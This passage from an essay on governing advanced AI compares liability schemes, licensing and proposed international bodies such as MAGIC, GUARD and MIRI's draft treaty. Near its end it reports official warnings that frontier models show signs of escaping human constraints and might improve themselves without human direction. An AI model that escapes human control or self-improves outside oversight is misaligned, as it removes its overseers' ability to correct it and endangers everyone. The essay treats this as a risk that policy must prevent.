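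Weil's approach, which he discussed on AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), relies on incentives. A developer collects the profits from a risky model, while strangers bear much of the risk. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would have a reason to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, and officials wouldn't have to identify those precautions. People also wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI explains that liability scales with the risk revealed by actual injuries. A company that is confident its model is safe should expect to pay very little.

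Negligence gives a weaker incentive. The victim usually has to identify something a careful developer would have done differently. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, there may be no such precaution, and the developer would then escape liability even though it could have chosen not to build the system.

*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against Weil's position. According to the post, people had seen dynamite and wild animals do damage before judges imposed strict liability, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. The post puts the chance of governments adopting strict liability below 15%. It favours fault-based liability in which the developer must prove that it was careful, as airlines must after some accidents. This is a reasonable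 compromise for ordinary harms, and the reversed burden of proof partly resembles affirmative safety evidence. But a developer could meet the standard by doing what every other developer does, even if none of them knows how to control the technology.

Both versions of liability run into trouble when the harm is larger than the company. In an invented case, a firm worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

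$$0.01 \times \$100\text{ trillion} = \$1\text{ trillion}$$

The firm can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If it expects to earn $20 billion from the release, it will go ahead, although society's expected loss is fifty times that gain. Liability also fails if the harm is human extinction, because nobody will be left to sue.

Weil's remedy is to make developers pay for near misses. Suppose a system does limited damage in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe. The court would award the victims compensation, and then add punitive damages for the much larger risk that the developer had taken. If *E* is the expected harm that no court could ever collect, and *q* is the chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, the award has to be

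$$D = \frac{E}{q}$$

for the developer to face the full expected cost. With a one-in-100,000 chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe, *E* is $1 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, the award would be $100 billion, which the firm could pay.

The original 1% risk is too large for this approach. Even if near misses had a 10% chance of occurring, the award would have to be $10 trillion, or twenty times the firm's value. Even if bankruptcy were certain, the firm would lose only half as much as the $1 trillion expected harm. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance against these awards, so that an insurer examines the risk and charges for it in advance. For a risk of this size, a fair premium would exceed the value of the whole firm, and the release could not go ahead. The insurer would in effect be deciding whether to allow the release, as a licensing authority would,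 with the same shortage of evidence about what the system might do.

The approach also faces legal obstacles. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would rule out a huge award for a small accident. The approach also depends on near misses coming first, but a system that behaved well until it was beyond anyone's control would give courts no earlier case to work with. Leahy and Alfour made a similar distinction in Canada, supporting liability only for current and near-future AI.

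### The law in December 2026

The closest existing match to strict liability is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must prove a defect, which courts can presume when the technical evidence is excessively hard to obtain. The directive provides only compensation, not the punitive damages for near misses that Weil proposes. American product law is often less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance from 1998 has judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, much as they would in a negligence case. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would partly match the proposals by creating a federal right to sue AI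 developers over defective products. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states did so in October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These suits could make a developer pay after harm, as Leahy wants, but they depend on alleged wrongdoing and concern harms to individual users, such as dangerous medical advice.

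The United States is further away on licensing. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full system would probably need substantial new legislation, and *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act empowers anyone to block a release. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would come nearest, by forbidding developers to deploy the largest models unless they take part in government testing, but it would not require them to pass the tests. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government, which Miotti and Wasil had argued against. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill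 after a safety backlash* (2026). Six companies have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). ControlAI and its allies had asked for outside checks, among other things, but these commitments are voluntary, and a company that failed its audit could still start its next training run without anyone's permission.

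## An international institution for advanced AI

National licences and liability rules bind only the developers that one country can reach. Duncan Wilson, one of the senators who questioned Leahy in April 2026, said that even if Canada persuaded its partners to stop superintelligence, it would be like squeezing Jell-O, because the work would move to countries that did not care. Leahy and his colleagues want rules that reach those countries too, but they have backed quite different institutions for doing this.

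### Three models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an inspectorate. States run their own reactors and declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. The agency cannot force a state to comply, though it can report violations to the UN Security Council.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model for a shared laboratory. According to Chatham House, CERN has mainly provided equipment too expensive for most countries, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and has focused on fundamental science rather than technical standards. Its members remain free to do physics research in their own countries.

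A third kind of body would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology. The United States proposed one for nuclear energy in 1946. Under this proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the much weaker IAEA was founded eleven years later.

Miotti and Wasil call MAGIC a "CERN for AI", but it would also certify the national regulators that oversee mid-sized training runs, and no one else could train above the compute cap. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that campaigners should push for an inspectorate instead. It adds that governments don't have to settle every technical threshold first, because the EU passed its AI Act before defining all of its thresholds, and states signed a general convention on the ozone layer before agreeing on detailed controls.

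Leahy's statements are closest to an inspectorate backed by force. He told the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications that his work in the United States mainly promotes a global "trust-but-verify regime". It would start with American allies such as Canada and the EU and, he hoped, later include potentially hostile countries. If a state or rogue group tried to build superintelligence anyway, he wanted others to reserve a right of self-defence, as they would against weapons of mass destruction. He did not recommend a shared laboratory at either of his Canadian hearings, and he told the House of Commons committee that if anyone builds superintelligence, "It doesn't matter who does it; there will be no benefits."

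### How MAGIC would work

Hausenloy and colleagues give MAGIC four features: it would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

The institution would be exclusive because member states would order cloud companies to block any training run above the cap, and would verify one another's enforcement. To make this last, members would also track AI chips, for example through a directory of who holds them. States that stayed outside, or joined and broke the rules, would lose access to the chips, their designs and the machines that make them. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, so a consortium without those suppliers would have little to withhold.

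MAGIC's safety-focused research would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that researchers could understand them and set firm limits on what they do. Once it could match existing capabilities with provably safe systems, MAGIC would slowly build more capable ones. If it could not prove safety, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safer designs may be less capable and that there is little empirical evidence for them so far. They also point out that if MAGIC found a way to get the same performance from a smaller black-box model, someone could apply the method to the largest models and make them far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its results before sharing them, even with members.

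This plan is outdated in one respect, because anyone can now download models stronger than the original GPT-4. MAGIC would spend its first years looking for a safe version of a kind of model that is already freely available.

For security, the facility would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and face prison for leaks. They could not take similar jobs afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. The example is odd because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. An AI model would be easier to steal than a bomb, because a thief who copied the weights would have the finished product.

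They also concede that putting all the work in one place could slow safety research, which benefits from competing approaches. A network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, would help with that but be harder to secure.

Finally, MAGIC would be collective, with membership open to every country and benefits shared among all members. The United States and China might lead the first coalition. Early products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and their results would cost almost nothing to share. General-purpose systems that automate much of the economy might follow, and members would have to divide the profits. But open membership conflicts with tight security. The proposed compromise is that every country joins the moratorium while few take part in the most sensitive research. Countries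 outside the laboratory would have to trust those inside, which would be difficult if it were working on the most powerful technology in the world.

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether their proposal is politically feasible or what laws it would require. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoria and build a treaty on those. This omission is the largest gap in the proposal, because the chip controls and the promise of shared benefits both depend on which countries join.

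### The timetable of 2023

Miotti and Wasil proposed that one major country, such as the United States or the United Kingdom, start by imposing a compute cap on its own developers, setting up an emergency shutdown system and drafting a treaty. A second summit would consider the treaty six months after the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months of the first summit. Members would get technical help from MAGIC, while countries that did not join would face export controls and possibly sanctions.

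The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. States would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware and negotiate in good faith to end the AI arms race. A reader commenting on *International treaty for global compute caps*, an online post about the draft, pointed out that the draft never defines "large concentrations". Without a definition, each government could decide for itself what to report.

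Before the summit, Miotti and Wasil also graded its possible outcomes. An "adequate" summit would acknowledge the extinction risk and agree in principle to limit scaling. An "insufficient" one would endorse voluntary measures and leave companies to govern themselves. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at the summit warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but set no limit on scaling, so the summit was insufficient by their scale.

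Governments instead set up ways to study the risk. The UK led the launch of an international scientific report on AI safety. Carnegie Endowment (2024) said the report had accomplished a great deal in a short time, despite its narrow scope and short mandate. Several countries founded AI safety institutes to test models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments, and the treaty was not on the agenda.

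*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that builds on the existing AI safety institutes. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits, and an international network of the institutes could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. This would greatly expand the powers of the institutes, which mostly advise governments and test models with the companies' cooperation.

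No country took even the first step of capping its own developers' compute. Gabriel Alfour, Leahy's co-founder at Conjecture, gave a good reason for this when he testified beside Leahy in December 2025. He thought every country would gain from banning superintelligence at home, since no country could control it. But chips and data centres are economically valuable, and he said no country should bear the cost of restricting them while others forge ahead. A compute cap is such a restriction, so under the 2023 route the first country would have had to do what Alfour now says none should have to do alone.

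### GUARD and the ban on superintelligence

*A Narrow Path* has three phases and introduces its international institutions in the second, Phase 1. This phase adds to the national laws of Phase 0 a treaty, a body to oversee it and a joint research project called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. These are meant to keep the national bans from collapsing because of rivalry between states or because a state or private group goes rogue. Phase 2 develops the science needed for powerful AI under human control, including ways to measure intelligence and to engineer systems that are safe by design.

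MAGIC would both regulate and develop advanced AI, whereas *A Narrow Path* gives oversight to one body and research to another, GUARD. MAGIC was meant as an immediate response to the race between companies, but countries would set up GUARD after they had stopped the race at home.

One reader of the plan's online announcement described the plan as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI with "a ban on competitors", and suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry. Industry support would not be worth giving GUARD shareholders who wanted it to build more capable systems quickly.

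The reader who criticised the draft treaty's definitions thought that a body that may one day build very advanced AI could not be part of a campaign to prohibit superintelligence. A compute cap rests on the claim that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and a system that escapes control is just as dangerous if an international organisation built it. The reader argued that if the cap is low enough for MAGIC to exceed safely, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects too, and that if exceeding it is dangerous, MAGIC should not do so either.

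This objection is strong if MAGIC simply trains larger models. It is weaker against the research plan, in which MAGIC would begin with existing capabilities and stop if it could not prove safety. Still, the exemption is harder to defend in public than a rule with no exceptions. Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship".

Leahy told the senators that countries should prohibit superintelligence because there is no scientific consensus that anyone can develop it safely, but he also said that generations of the best scientists could make a lot of progress on the problem. A joint project that did this research without building superintelligence would fit his reasoning, but a project allowed to build it based on its own safety assessment would not.

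Two other designs deal with the problem more directly. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would confine very high-risk AI to a joint laboratory and prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity, even in that laboratory. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and ban it above 10^24, and does not rely on a joint project to build more powerful AI.

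| Design | Who could work on the most advanced AI | When the restriction could end |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | MAGIC alone | When MAGIC's researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence of safety |
| *A Narrow Path* | GUARD would do joint research, under a ban on superintelligence | After at least 20 years |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | A joint laboratory, except for AI that poses an extreme risk | When sufficient safety measures exist |
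| MIRI's draft | Nobody above 10^24 FLOP | When proper safeguards exist, potentially after decades |

### Who controls the controller

MAGIC would set the compute cap, certify the regulators working below it, respond to emergencies and run the only project allowed above it. It would also help decide whether its own systems were safe. If the research succeeded, whoever directed MAGIC would control systems able to do much of the world's work and would have no competitor. Miotti and Wasil promise "democratic oversight", but neither they nor Hausenloy and colleagues say how members would vote. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could stop MAGIC from acting against it, but it is hard to see why either would join under majority voting.

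Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from this danger in its work-in-progress note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The note favours a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. The project would still have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a time, but its rules would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Several governments would have to cooperate before anyone could misuse the system, which is an improvement on a project run by a single government.

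But Forethought's project would leave out China, which would see a monopoly held by American allies as a reason to race or to sabotage the project. MAGIC would give China a seat and so a better reason to comply, but it would also put China and the United States inside the same secure laboratory. Forethought's project would solve the power problem better than MAGIC, but it is further from what Leahy wants because it is meant to build AGI.

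The *Framework Convention* suggests dividing the powers among separate bodies, with a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a laboratory and some way to settle disputes. This would prevent the laboratory from setting its own limits or inspecting itself. Separating oversight from research in Phase 1 would have some of the same benefit, provided that the same few governments do not dominate both. An institution that only inspects has less power to abuse, but MIRI acknowledges in its draft that there is some risk of authoritarianism even without a joint project, since governments would gain new powers to monitor computing and research.

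### Why a state would comply

Leahy and Alfour's case for compliance is that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, so a government that understood this would not want to cheat. It depends on governments agreeing with them. Suppose a government thinks that racing would end in disaster with probability *q*, at a cost of *L*, and would otherwise win a prize worth *V*. If it considers only its own choice, racing looks worthwhile when

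$$(1-q)V > qL$$

or when *L* is less than (1 − *q*)/*q* times *V*. At a 90% chance of disaster, racing makes no sense unless the prize is at least nine times as large as the loss. At 10%, roughly the chance of extinction that MIRI's draft attributes to many experts, the loss has to exceed nine times the prize to deter the government. Extinction should easily be bad enough. But a government may doubt the estimate, or expect a rival to go ahead anyway, in which case holding back would not protect it. Verification helps with the second problem by showing each side that the other has stopped. It does nothing about the first.

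A treaty also has to work inside very different political systems, and *A Narrow Path* fits China's poorly. It relies on national regulators that can stop powerful companies and projects. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party leadership, so they could hardly stop a project that the leadership wanted. Local officials also have reason to be lenient with AI companies, because growth and investment help their careers. China is trying hard to make enough chips of its own, and a country in that position may join the treaty to keep buying foreign chips, then leave once it no longer needs them.

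Negotiators could strengthen the treaty by seeking a commitment from the Party's top leadership, tying local officials' promotion partly to compliance, and giving international inspectors direct access to data centres so that enforcement did not rest on domestic regulators. They could also offer benefits that outlast members' dependence on foreign chips, such as shared research or guarantees about what rivals are doing. Those guarantees seem the most important benefit to members that can make their own chips, because no country can produce them alone. American promises need checking too, because one president's executive order on AI lasted only until the next president took office. Companies everywhere would have commercial reasons to evade the limits, whatever their governments had signed.

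MIRI's draft agreement relies on leadership by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of an agreement to prohibit superintelligence. It would begin with transparency and confidence-building, then add firmer commitments as verification improves. Members would try to bring in the remaining states and would act against prohibited projects outside the agreement. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would deny AI chips to states that refused to join. It was published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers.

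MIRI's draft agreement is meant to achieve at least as much adherence as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would be a remarkable success by diplomatic standards, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons and are outside that treaty. The world has survived their weapons so far, but if Leahy is right, it would not survive even one superintelligence, so the agreement would need a better record than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it fell short, the remaining option would be the self-defence Leahy described to the senators, and a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could itself start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

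### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government has proposed a body like MAGIC or GUARD. ControlAI now works towards a looser arrangement, which its page about Canada describes as an international coalition to prevent superintelligence. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, people at a 2026 meeting in Ottawa suggested that Canada could lead a coalition of middle powers, and some privately doubted that the United States was a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. A coalition without the United States could not regulate most frontier developers directly. It would have some leverage if it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because the chip industry depends on suppliers there.

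Britain has made the most prominent offer. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

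Burnham's warning about self-improving AI is very close to Leahy's, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the announced topics do not include a compute cap or a ban on superintelligence. Independent checks could grow into an inspectorate if states agreed to let foreigners carry them out. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Miotti and Wasil wanted Britain or the United States to legislate first and bring other countries a working example.

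China's public statements on AI have become more alarmed. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing would simply dismiss the subject. But it does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and Washington has not offered to open American ones.
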